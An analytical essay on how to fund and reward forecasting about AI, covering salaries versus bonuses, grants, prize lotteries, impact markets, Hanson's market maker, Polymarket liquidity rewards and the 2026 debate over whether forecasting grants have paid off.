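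A firm that sells forecasts by subscription earns more by keeping them from people who haven't paid. If its customers are investors, it may even earn more from 20 of them than from 2,000, because a forecast of chip demand is worth less to a fund when rival funds also have it.

Forecasters on client contracts work on whatever the client wants to know. A large advantage is that somebody probably intends to use the answer. But an investment firm that asks how many chips AI companies will buy next year has no reason to pay for a forecast of how many translators will need retraining.

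A grantmaker that funds work for the public's benefit has to decide what counts as a benefit. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in February 2026, invited people to build AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. The foundation planned to judge each proposal by its chance of success and by how much it could improve high-stakes decisions, especially about global catastrophic risks. It wanted forecasts that someone could act on. As a counterexample, it described a candidate's chance of winning an election moving from 45% to 60%, which gives most people no clear reason to do anything differently. These criteria are sensible, but they reflect one foundation's priorities. They gave a forecaster who hoped for a grant more reason to study engineered pandemics than the future of school exams, regardless of which the public might have preferred.

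### Paying for what is easy to score

Paying forecasters for accuracy, which seems the obvious thing to reward, could lead them to neglect work that is harder to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding whatever is easiest to measure can make the work worse. It discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went beyond drilling and was caught in 1989 giving her classes the answers to a statewide test.

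In the main version of their model, a worker finds effort equally hard whichever task she spends it on, so a bonus for one task draws her attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure her performance on one task, the smaller the bonus should be for any other task she could spend that time on. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure part of the job well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

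Paying forecasters for accuracy on scored questions can draw their time away from other useful work. Suppose a forecaster works 40 hours a week, and her funder wants her to spend 20 refining her probabilities on questions that will resolve this year and 20 cleaning data and writing explanations for other people to use. On a flat salary, she has no financial reason to refuse. If the funder adds a bonus that works out at $10 for each hour spent on the scored questions, she earns $10 more for every hour she moves to them from the other work. Many other useful things go unscored for years or forever, including forecasts for 2040, well-chosen questions, and warnings about dangers nobody had asked about. A forecaster paid only by her Brier score has no financial reason to point out that a question is a bad one.

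A fixed salary works only if the forecaster will do a decent job without a bonus. This is probably true of people who forecast because they enjoy it, and less so of contractors. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest for steadier pay. Metaculus does something close to this in its tournament on AI and jobs. It offers $30,000 for accuracy and $5,000 for high-quality comments, and separately pays a team of its best forecasters to share their predictions and reasons.

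Paying forecasters for how much they produce can be worse than paying them by score. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated prediction markets in which a sponsor paid a monitor to report evidence. When the sponsor paid for each report, the monitor repeatedly filed the same evidence. An average of 2.22 contracts per run were settled wrongly, compared with 0.80 when the sponsor paid only for new evidence, and paying per report gave the worse result in 34 of 40 runs. A simulation can't show how human researchers would behave, but a funder who counts published forecasts or page views gives them a similar incentive.

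### Grants and commissions

General support is money that an organisation can spend as it sees fit, like Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI. The funder takes nearly all the risk, because it pays in full even if the staff choose their projects badly. In return, the staff can drop an outdated question and start on a better one the same week, which matters in a field where a benchmark can go from hard to useless in a year. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also favours general support when the best parts of the work are the hardest to measure. But general support rewards having the funder's trust. A well-known organisation can keep its funding for some time on reputation alone, while a newcomer with better ideas may get nothing.

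A project grant pays for one specified piece of work. Coefficient Giving expected its typical grant to be $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. The funder still loses its money if the project fails, but it does get to choose the project. Applicants risk writing a proposal for nothing, and in 2026 that risk was larger than they had been told. Coefficient Giving had planned to award $8–10 million, but less than three weeks after the deadline it announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer projects than promised.

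Project grants go to applicants with convincing plans. Coefficient Giving looked for a realistic budget, relevant experience and signs that similar projects had worked before. These criteria are reasonable, but together they favour work that resembles earlier work. Plans also go out of date quickly in this field. By the time a team has spent two years building a specialised AI forecaster, an ordinary chatbot may forecast better.

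With a commissioned study, the client chooses the question and usually agrees the price in advance, so the forecaster loses money if the work takes longer than expected. The client risks paying for a poor answer, since it can't check a forecast for 2035 on delivery. Commissions work best when somebody has to make a particular decision by a particular date. They work badly when the client asks the wrong question, keeps a useful answer to itself, or hopes for a particular result. A contract can deal with secrecy by requiring publication, at least of the data, as happened when the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency hired Epoch AI.

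### Prizes and exaggeration

Prizes move much of the risk to the entrants. If 100 people compete for one prize, 99 of them work for nothing. This appeals to sponsors because they can reach talented people they have never heard of and pay only the best. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single large prize also brings publicity and avoids many small payments. One of its examples is the $1 million Netflix offered for the best predictions of how its users would rate films.

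An entrant who wants the prize has to beat the others, which is not the same as being accurate. Suppose two people forecast the same event, and the one with the better score wins. One of them believes the chance is 80% and expects her rival to say 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. By her own estimate, she quadruples her chance of winning by reporting a number she doesn't believe. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because honesty gives her the best expected score but not the best chance of finishing first.

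In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. He explained afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Some of his effort went into predicting the other contestants rather than the basketball. Status can have the same effect as money. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster.

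Witkowski and colleagues proved that if the scores alone decide the winner, with no element of chance, honesty can't always be an entrant's single best choice. They therefore proposed a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. Each of *n* entrants has this chance of winning:

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the other entrants)

A score here is 1 minus the Brier penalty, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the example, an honest report of 80% gives the forecaster a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Given her beliefs, her overall chance is 50.5%. Reporting 95% would lower it to 49.4%, so she now does slightly better by being honest.

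Under this repair, the best forecaster in a contest with 100 entrants can never have more than a 2% chance of winning, which would make the contest hard to advertise. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, if the questions are independent. Questions about AI are seldom independent. Someone who correctly expects fast progress will tend to do well on benchmark scores, company revenue and chip sales together, so 50 such questions may separate skill from luck little better than five would. The proof that honest forecasting is the best strategy in this version also assumes that entrants see the questions as unrelated.

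A sponsor willing to give up the headline prize can avoid the lottery by paying everyone according to a proper scoring rule. Exaggeration also does less harm when readers see only a combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones, although more advanced formulas usually beat plain averaging and can make good use of honest answers. Exaggeration does the most harm to readers who look up the winner and trust that person's numbers.

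### Paying after the results are in

A funder who finds it hard to pick good projects can wait and reward the ones that worked, but someone else has to pay for the work in the meantime. In an impact market, investors do this by buying shares in a project at the start. A charitable funder later buys those shares at a price that reflects how much good the project did. The investors take the risk, and they profit if they are good at spotting useful work early.

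Manifund ran a trial of this with forecasting projects in 2023. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, which ranged from a podcast to a tool for working out how much to bet. The organisers had promised at least $20,000 to buy the shares back about six months later. Five judges valued each project, and the median became the price. The prices totalled $21,125, and the organisers then added $10,000 for two projects they particularly liked. Even so, only three of the 18 made money for their investors. The most profitable was a lecturer's workshops on reasoning. One investor had bought all the shares for $300, and the judges valued them at $7,500, so the lecturer received none of that money.

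The market was supposed to direct money to work that the funders would value, but it often failed to. The largest investment, $8,000, subsidised real-money contracts on Polymarket, and the judges had trouble seeing what these added to the many contracts already there. Nobody invested in a news site built around prediction-market odds. Its founder paid for it himself, and the judges later valued it at $6,000.

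Waiting also helped less than the organisers had hoped, because some projects were still unfinished when the judges met, and the judges had to predict their success instead of observing it. For one of these projects, one judge recommended $50,000, while the median recommendation was $1,000. Another problem was that one person was an investor, a judge and a donor at the same time. One of the organisers rated the trial 4 out of 10.

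This was a small first attempt, and some of the faults look fixable. The time limit is harder to fix for long forecasts. Six months is enough to see whether people use a new tool, but investors who paid for a forecast of 2035 would have to wait until then to learn what it was worth. They would want a large reward for waiting and some assurance that the funder would still exist.

### A market maker that is meant to lose money

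Prediction markets can fail because too few people use them. A trader who arrives at an empty market finds nobody to trade with and leaves, and the next one does the same. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, called this a chicken-and-egg problem. A sponsor can solve it by paying for a market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell. Ordinary market makers try to earn a profit, but in a subsidised market the sponsor accepts a loss so that informed traders can profit by correcting the price. Chen and Pennock suggested treating this loss as the cost of gathering information.

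The best-known design comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, presented an automated market maker that also works when only one person turns up, and Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, worked out its properties in more detail. Suppose a question has *n* possible outcomes, and a share in an outcome pays $1 if that outcome occurs. If traders hold *q*₁ shares in the first outcome, *q*₂ in the second and so on, a cost function records how much they have paid in total:

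*C*(*q*) = *b* · ln Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)

A buyer of shares pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The current price of a share in outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes. Prices therefore always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do.

The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. A larger *b* increases both what traders can win and what the sponsor can lose. If all *n* outcomes start at the same price, the most the sponsor can lose is *b* · ln *n*. On a yes/no question this is about 0.693*b*, so a sponsor willing to lose $1 million can set *b* at about $1.44 million.

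Suppose the price of "Yes" starts at 50% and a trader has good reason to think the chance is 80%. She buys 2 million shares for $1,321,928, which moves the price to 80%. If the answer is Yes, she receives $2 million, a profit of $678,072. If it is No, she loses everything she paid. Her expected gain is 0.8 × $678,072 − 0.2 × $1,321,928, or about $278,000. The table gives the same calculation for other price corrections.

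| Price moves from 50% to | Trader pays | Expected gain if the new price is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $152,000 | $7,200 |
| 60% | $322,000 | $29,000 |
| 80% | $1,322,000 | $278,000 |
| 95% | $3,322,000 | $714,000 |

Large corrections pay far more than small ones, so people have the most reason to study questions whose prices they suspect are badly wrong. Hanson showed that the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade. If one person moves the price from 50% to 70% and another moves it from 70% to 80%, they share the profit that a single trader would have made by moving it from 50% to 80%.

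The "worst possible" loss is more likely than it sounds. If the answer becomes obvious while the market is still open, traders will push the price almost all the way to 0% or 100%, and the sponsor will lose nearly the full $1 million. Suppose the trader has moved the price to 80% and the event then happens. The first person to read the news can buy the underpriced shares and make about $322,000 just for being quick. A sponsor who wants to pay for foresight should therefore close the market before the answer is likely to come out, or reduce the subsidy as that date nears. Chen, Peng and colleagues propose spreading a fixed budget over a contract's life according to when evidence is likely to arrive.

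The sponsor's losses also depend on the starting price. Hanson showed that a sponsor minimizes its expected loss by starting at its own best estimate. If a sponsor believes an event has a 5% chance, starts the price there and keeps *b* at $1.44 million, it should expect to lose about $286,000, provided the 5% is right and the answer becomes certain before the market closes. But if the event happens, the loss could reach $4.3 million. To limit the worst loss to $1 million, the sponsor would have to cut *b* to about $334,000.

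A subsidy only partly makes up for markets' weakness at forecasting distant or unlikely events. If a ten-year contract pays no interest and savings earn 4% a year, the trader in the example would stop buying once the price reached 54%. If a market on a rare disaster starts at 1% and the sponsor is willing to lose up to $1 million, someone who correctly lowers the price to 0.1% can expect to gain only about $1,500. A subsidy also doesn't buy rationales, whereas at LEAP's rates the $278,000 would pay 139 experts to answer surveys and write rationales for a year.

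### A million dollars on each of 100 questions

Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, considers putting 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity (money that stands ready to trade). He thinks this would help society orient itself, because sceptics and enthusiasts would both see prices backed by real money and find it harder to ignore being wrong. He would support the project if funding were abundant, but he doesn't think it is the most efficient way to spend $100 million on forecasting AI. He would rather strengthen a few organisations, which he thinks could do a good job for less. He isn't a neutral judge, since his own organisation, Sentinel, watches for large-scale catastrophes and might receive some of that money. However, $100 million is about twice the donations that Epoch AI lists since June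 2022, which suggests that it could fund a lot of other work.

Polymarket, like Kalshi, uses an order book instead of Hanson's market maker. Traders post offers, and a trade happens when somebody accepts one. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out that better predictions don't guarantee profit in such a market, since a good forecaster also needs a suitable betting strategy and someone to bet against. "$1 million of liquidity" has no single meaning in an order book, so the sponsor could provide it in at least two ways.

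The sponsor could post the offers itself. Suppose it puts up $500,000 to buy "No" and another $500,000 to buy "Yes", both at 48 cents a share. A trader who believes that "Yes" has an 80% chance can take the other side of all the "No" bids by paying 52 cents for each share of "Yes". She would expect to gain about $292,000, slightly more than she would get from Hanson's market maker. But her trade uses up the first $500,000, and the sponsor then has to decide where to set its next offer. Hanson's formula sets the next price automatically. A person doing the job would be tempted to withdraw the offers whenever an informed trader seemed to be coming, which is when the subsidy is supposed to pay out.

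Professional market makers seem to protect themselves in a similar way. In the five-minute Bitcoin contracts, persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit from shares they held until settlement. According to Zang and colleagues, these makers must have quoted prices outside the range where news would move the price, because otherwise informed traders would have taken their money. Their model implies that such quotes keep informed traders away, and that those traders would move to a market maker like Hanson's if one were available. This evidence comes from a very fast kind of contract, and none of it comes from a place where both systems operate. If the pattern also holds for AI questions, much of the money offered to ordinary market makers would not reach the people with the best information.

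The other method is to pay the market makers. Anyone can now do this on any Polymarket contract, van Haaster reports in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, but sponsors can't take the money back afterwards. Polymarket distributes these rewards according to the size of traders' offers and how close their prices are to the middle of the market. If offers up to 3 cents away qualify, an offer 1 cent away earns four times as much per share as one 2 cents away. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so a trader can collect rewards on a question about AI without having an opinion on AI.

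Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* describes the effects of one such payment. On 17 February 2026, somebody added about $70,000 in rewards to a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. Within minutes, the total offers in the order book grew to about 15 times their previous level. The share of the time that a trader could buy $100,000 of "Yes" rose from 4.3% to 100%, and the number of active market makers more than doubled. Telonex, which sells market data, presents this as a success. The payment did help anyone who wanted to place a large bet, but there was no new information for the price to reflect.

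Deeper markets can still help indirectly, because informed traders earn more when they can place larger bets, which gives them more reason to do research. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* favours paying market makers but leaves open how much money good forecasts require. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that a market can become easier to trade in on average but harsher for slower or less informed traders. A sponsor also can't judge the result by the gap between buying and selling prices. In *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), markets with wider gaps had smaller forecast errors, apparently because niche questions attract specialists.

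The simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that the value of liquidity depends on which other improvements have already been made to a market. Making liquidity ideal added 0.37 to their measure of market quality when it was the first improvement, and nothing when it was the last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. If these results apply to real markets, a sponsor who paid only for liquidity would soon find that traders had no more information to trade on, and would then do better to pay for data of the kind Epoch AI collects.

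The plan also needs 100 good questions. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* suggests that Polymarket and Kalshi may have changed society so little because they don't have the right ones. A workable contract needs an outcome that people can check, a source that will keep publishing the figures, an event too large for traders to influence, and enough public interest. Many important questions about AI fail at least one of these tests, for instance because only an AI company knows the answer. Order books have a further problem with questions that have many possible answers, such as the year in which AI will first do something, because each answer trades as a separate contract. Zang and colleagues found that buying every possible answer cost more than the guaranteed $1 payout, and that the excess grew with the number of answers, whereas Hanson's prices always add up to 1.

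Sempere's doubts about the $100 million therefore seem justified. If $70,000 can make an order book 15 times deeper, $1 million a question is probably far more than is needed to make a market deep, and AI forecasting needs other things more than depth. A sponsor could learn a good deal by subsidizing ten questions at different levels, some on an order book and some with Hanson's market maker, and asking a paid panel the same questions. That would cost a few million dollars at most.

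### Money released by a forecast

Sempere also suggests using forecasts to decide when to release funding. A foundation might promise $100 million for defence once an AI-enabled cyberattack has caused more than $1 billion in damage. It could act earlier by releasing the money when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. A funder that doubts the danger is real can still make this promise, because it expects never to pay, and the money will be available for defence if it turns out to be wrong.

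The funder risks paying to prepare for an attack that never comes. If it releases money when the forecast probability of an attack reaches 5%, and the forecast is well calibrated, no attack will follow about 19 times out of 20. That is acceptable for cheap preparations, such as drafting plans and signing contracts with security firms, but less so for spending the whole sum. The defenders risk being unprepared, because they can't hire staff with money that may never arrive. They need some of it in advance.

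A threshold also gives people a reason to push the forecast past it. Suppose the trigger is 50%, the correct price is 40%, and the market uses Hanson's design with a maximum loss of $1 million. Someone who wants the $100 million released can buy "Yes" until the price reaches 50%, at an expected loss of about $29,000. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back down, but if the rule uses the price at a single moment, they may be too late. Manipulation is more expensive in deeper markets. In the contract that Telonex studied, raising the price by one cent cost 7.8 times as much after the rewards began. A funder can also make manipulation harder by using the average price over several weeks, or by requiring a market and an expert panel to agree.

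Tying the money to a market's forecast also creates a circular problem. If the $100 million would prevent most attacks, a trader who expects the funder to release it should lower her forecast, and the price may then stay below the level that triggers its release. A trigger works better when it depends on something the money won't change, such as whether AI systems can break into a well-defended network in a controlled test. The funder then has to judge for itself how much closer a real attack is if AI systems pass that test.

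## Whether the money spent so far has paid off

A forecast is worth buying if the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by the gain when it does, exceeds its cost. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $100 million preparing workers for AI and can first buy a $500,000 study of which occupations will shrink. Suppose also that if the study changes the foundation's plans, the budget will do 20% more good, a gain worth $20 million. The study breaks even if it has a 2.5% chance of changing the plans, since 2.5% of $20 million is $500,000.

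The study can also change a decision for the worse. If a third of the changes lose 20% instead of gaining it, the average gain falls to about $6.7 million and the break-even chance rises to 7.5%. Sharing the study lowers the break-even chance. If ten foundations with budgets of this size read it, and none of the changes is a mistake, the break-even chance is 0.25% for each foundation.

Under this test, even an accurate study is worth nothing unless it could change a decision. Suppose a ministry can spend $40 million to prevent a wave of AI-enabled fraud that would cost $100 million. It should spend the money if the chance of the fraud is above 40%, and it currently believes the chance is 20%. One study has a 25% chance of raising that estimate to 50% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 10%. At 50%, the ministry spends $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million and comes out $10 million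 ahead. At 10%, it does nothing, as it would have done without the study. The study is therefore worth a quarter of $10 million, or $2.5 million. A second study that could only move the estimate to between 10% and 35% would be worth nothing to this ministry, however precise it was.

Applying the test to real grants requires knowing what readers would have done without the forecast. When people began arguing in 2026 over whether donors should keep funding forecasting at all, they mostly lacked this information.

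### The case for stopping

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026), Marcus Abramovitch argued that effective altruists had put close to $100 million into forecasting without tangible gains. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has made a mid-five-figure sum on real-money markets, but he knew of no forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision. He compared forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose admirers look for problems it might solve. Other causes that the same donors support have gotten hens out of cages and provided malaria nets, which he credits with saving about 200,000 lives.

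Abramovitch also argued that if forecasts were very useful, donors would mostly be hiring teams of forecasters or subsidising markets on important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and tools. Donors can reasonably fund projects that will probably fail, but they have to stop when those projects do fail. He suspects that the grants continue because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture. Correcting a market from 57% to 53% feels productive, whether or not anybody will use the number.

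The $100 million is a rough figure that Abramovitch reached by adding up entries in the foundation's grant lists. It includes general platforms and software as well as AI forecasts. The head of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy that gets most of its income from clients, corrected him for including it among groups that had received millions. In the discussion under Abramovitch's post, one commenter put yearly spending from donors concerned with AI and the long-term future at about $10 million, while another wrote that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund alone had granted $15.9 million in 2025.

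With the 20% gain assumed above, $100 million of grants would break even by improving $500 million of other spending. That is a lot of spending for a field with few visible users to influence, but not for one that informs governments. So whether the grants have paid off depends heavily on who has been using the forecasts.

### A reply that rests on confidential work

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026) that the institute has informed AI companies' rules on when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at US and UK agencies. It can't publish the details of most of this work. Its staff have also presented to the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's AI testing centre and the UK's science and technology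 department. The public record consists mainly of citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and several newspapers.

Rosenberg thinks forecasting should be compared with other research that serves the public, such as Our World in Data's charts, Epoch AI's measurements and think tanks' policy reports. The benefits of such work are spread over many readers and are hard to trace. He added that governments and donors are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, so it seems sensible to spend a very small fraction of that on learning more about where AI is going. If "many billions" means $5 billion, forecasts would have to make a tenth of that spending 20% more effective to justify the whole $100 million.

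He also conceded that the field's impact had fallen far short of what he once dreamed of, and that he was unsure whether it would be large enough in future. Much of his case was that serious attempts to help decision-makers had begun only a few years earlier. His own institute was a little over three years old.

Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume that they overrate it. Rosenberg had disclosed his position at the start, and the warning also applies to other defenders of forecasting in the thread, such as the head of the Swift Centre. Abramovitch was arguing against his own interest, since his ranking would bring him more status if people thought forecasting useful. He also denied that diffuse benefits excuse a lack of numbers. The institute could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its work had made that change,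 which are the two quantities in the break-even test. He offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and review the evidence.

Rosenberg said that the institute had shared its confidential cases with its funders and asked them to assess the value. The funders may have done this, and done it well, but nobody else can check the result. For outsiders, a claim to have influenced an important decision that can't be described should count as weak evidence. It carries some weight because agencies and companies would hardly spend time on forecasts they thought worthless, but it doesn't show whether they acted on them.

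Another critic doubted that influence on AI companies was a benefit. He thought the companies' safety rules were poor or ignored, and that forecasters who put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% or less might have made the rules worse. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work for companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That answers part of the objection, but agreement between two groups doesn't show that either is right, and evidence that a forecast changed a decision doesn't show that it made the decision better.

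Another commenter observed that little remained of Rosenberg's defence without its AI examples. Rosenberg largely accepted this, because most of the institute's funding has gone to AI. He would like donors to treat measuring AI as a field alongside technical safety research and governance. This is reasonable, but it means a forecasting grant has to do more good than another AI safety grant, as well as cover its cost.

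### Getting officials to use a forecast

The founder of Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs, two companies that have sold forecasting software for 20 years, thinks both sides misjudged the problem. Much of the foundation money was meant to influence governments, especially the US government. He considers that extremely expensive, and thinks people who see $8 million as a large grant don't know what the work costs. By his account, a team needs former senior officials to get a meeting with the people who hold budgets. If the meeting goes well, contracting takes months and may fail because the agency has no suitable type of contract.

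His companies have worked with more than 150 firms, agencies and think tanks. He reported that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. A manager who acted on an unwelcome forecast might have to admit a mistake or give up some control. He has an obvious interest in blaming the customers instead of the product, but his account fits the experience of Metaculus, whose well-calibrated forecasts have had little effect on institutions.

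If he is right, donors have been paying to make forecasts more accurate when getting them used would have added more value. Suppose a forecast has a 1% chance of changing a $100 million budget because the manager seldom reads forecasts. Greater accuracy might raise the gain from a changed decision from $20 million to $22 million, which adds $20,000 to the forecast's expected value. Persuading the manager to take the forecast seriously might raise the 1% chance to 5%, which adds $800,000.

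A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, also a superforecaster, made a similar point in the thread, arguing that hardly any institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%, so more research on fine calibration is probably not worth funding. Founders Pledge had recently paid for a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security. Nearly everyone the grantmaker consulted about that grant saw good forecasts as almost a by-product of work they cared about more, such as asking useful questions, finding out where colleagues disagree and breaking an argument into parts. The grantmaker agreed that there had been more enthusiasm than the evidence justified but thought it too early to call the spending a failure.

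The Swift Centre's head agreed that donors had spent too much, mostly on platforms and research, but said that they had never funded the direct application of forecasts to decisions. His organisation was advising a UK minister's team on a central policy and had worked with leading AI companies. Paying clients are decent evidence that such work is useful, because they judged it worth the price to them. But their fees show that some of the most useful forecasting can support itself without grants.

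Abramovitch doubted the need for elaborate methods and suggested asking three smart people instead. An economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, replied that this was also forecasting, and that research had improved it. In her data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and other small adjustments cut the remainder by about 60% again, leaving roughly 16% of the original error. Five forecasters were enough for much of the first gain. Her figures are good evidence that research on forecasting can improve accuracy cheaply. She knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, and was preparing one.

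### Scenarios instead of probabilities

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted much of the criticism as it applied to forecasts in which many people answer short questions and each spend little time on them. He thought the record of such forecasts so far was not great, but he expected them to become more useful as AI advances and the important questions become easier to define. He was more excited about work like *AI 2027*, in which a few people think hard about a subject for a long time. He thought such work was valuable mainly for the new ways of thinking it introduces, and less for its specific numbers.

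Abramovitch expected the scenario's aggressive predictions to fail and to make people who worry about AI look like the boy who cried wolf. One version of the scenario has robots filling large parts of the sea by early 2030, and he offered to bet that they would not take over even 20% of the oceans by the end of 2032. Lifland put the chance that they would at about a third. He had been pleased that many readers compared events with the scenario's general direction and did not treat its dates as a confident prediction.

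Rosenberg cites *AI 2027* as the basis of popular YouTube videos and as an example of how forecasts affect careers and public debate. With that much attention, it easily passes the first part of the test, the chance of changing a decision. But the attention also makes any errors more harmful. If the scenario is badly wrong about timing, thousands of people may have chosen the wrong job or degree because of it. Its influence alone therefore doesn't show whether the money behind it did good or harm.

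### The tournament that helped start a grant programme

The best-documented case of a forecast affecting a decision comes from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war estimated the chances of catastrophe and human extinction during this century. They forecast alone, then argued in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and later in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, hoping to learn why the two groups disagreed.

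The participants expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also indicated that disagreements about AI's effects on the world did not stem from different views of benchmark progress, so higher scores alone would do little to settle them. Both findings suggested that the field needed better tests. According to Rosenberg, Coefficient Giving told the institute that the tournament had influenced its decision to invite proposals for improved AI benchmarks, and the foundation cited the tournament in its public announcement.

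This decision is documented, but the value of the tournament's contribution is harder to estimate. As an invented example, suppose the programme gave out $20 million, did 20% more good than whatever the foundation would have funded instead, and was 25 percentage points more likely to happen because of the tournament. The tournament would then deserve credit for $1 million in added value. However, the foundation might have noticed without the tournament that models were becoming too capable for existing tests. It was also a major funder of forecasting, so the example shows that forecasts can influence a donor who already believes in them, while Abramovitch was asking about everyone else.

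### Experts who expected too little

Wrong forecasts can also be useful if their errors show whom to trust. Rosenberg wrote that most forecasters have substantially underestimated the growth of AI's abilities, and that typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him on benchmark questions. He made an exception for studies of how much AI helps people with particular tasks.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how well the best AI system would do in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI's benchmark results outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. The proofs of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems in the autumn of 2026 also came sooner than expected, as the median expert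 had given a 10% chance of even one such success by the end of 2027.

If a panel has been too cautious about benchmarks for several years, its next benchmark forecast is probably too low as well, and an official who knows this can adjust for it. But the same correction may not apply to other subjects, and Rosenberg considers the evidence on adoption, social effects and risk much less clear. A labour ministry would have little basis for raising every forecast of job losses because experts had underrated AI's programming skills.

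Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the organisers of a separate survey, examined that survey's predictions of benchmark scores, company revenue and similar measures for 2025. AI companies' revenue exceeded the forecasts, contrary to a common belief that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate real-world effects. People who expected general AI before 2030 predicted about as accurately as those who expected it later, so one year of results gave little help in choosing between the two views, although that choice matters most for policy.

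That survey was also cheap. One organiser logged 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that others had spent 20 to 60 hours in total. He still called the decision to run it borderline, because he was unsure that it had much impact. LEAP costs far more. If 277 experts complete a full year of surveys, their fees come to about $554,000, not counting staff pay. Under the assumptions of the opening example, the fees break even if the panel has a 2.8% chance of improving how one $100 million budget is spent.

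### LEAP's newer rounds and a misread percentage

LEAP's ninth and tenth rounds shifted from AI's capabilities to its effects on people. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, along with losses from cybercrime, the decline of large democracies into authoritarian rule, and the chance that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Many questions assumed a particular pace of AI progress, so that readers could compare the risks under slow and rapid progress.

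The tenth round, from August 2026, covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, rapid progress could lead to over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Pension funds would have to revise their calculations if people lived that much longer, but their managers would need to know how likely rapid progress is before acting on the forecast.

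LEAP's best-known number on this point is 23%, the share of panelists that the average expert expected to say in 2030 that events had most resembled the "rapid" scenario for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported it as a 23% chance that AI would follow that scenario by 2030, then corrected the wording after readers objected that the panel had answered a different question (comments on *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, could have given the same answer. The pension fund therefore can't multiply 23% by ten years of extra life to get a meaningful estimate of the expected gain.

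The institute deserves credit for the quick correction, which outsiders could request only because the wording was public. But the episode shows that a forecast can lose its value by the time it reaches readers. Rosenberg says the panel is also limited because it includes few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, which makes it hard to test their view against the more gradual one. He plans to recruit more of them, and the institute is trying to identify the panelists whose AI forecasts have been most accurate.

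### The closing of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving, the field's main donor, had already reorganised its spending by the time Abramovitch published his post. It closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, a little over a month after telling applicants that the fund was winding down. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Its own grantmakers also still estimate the probability of different outcomes for their grants.

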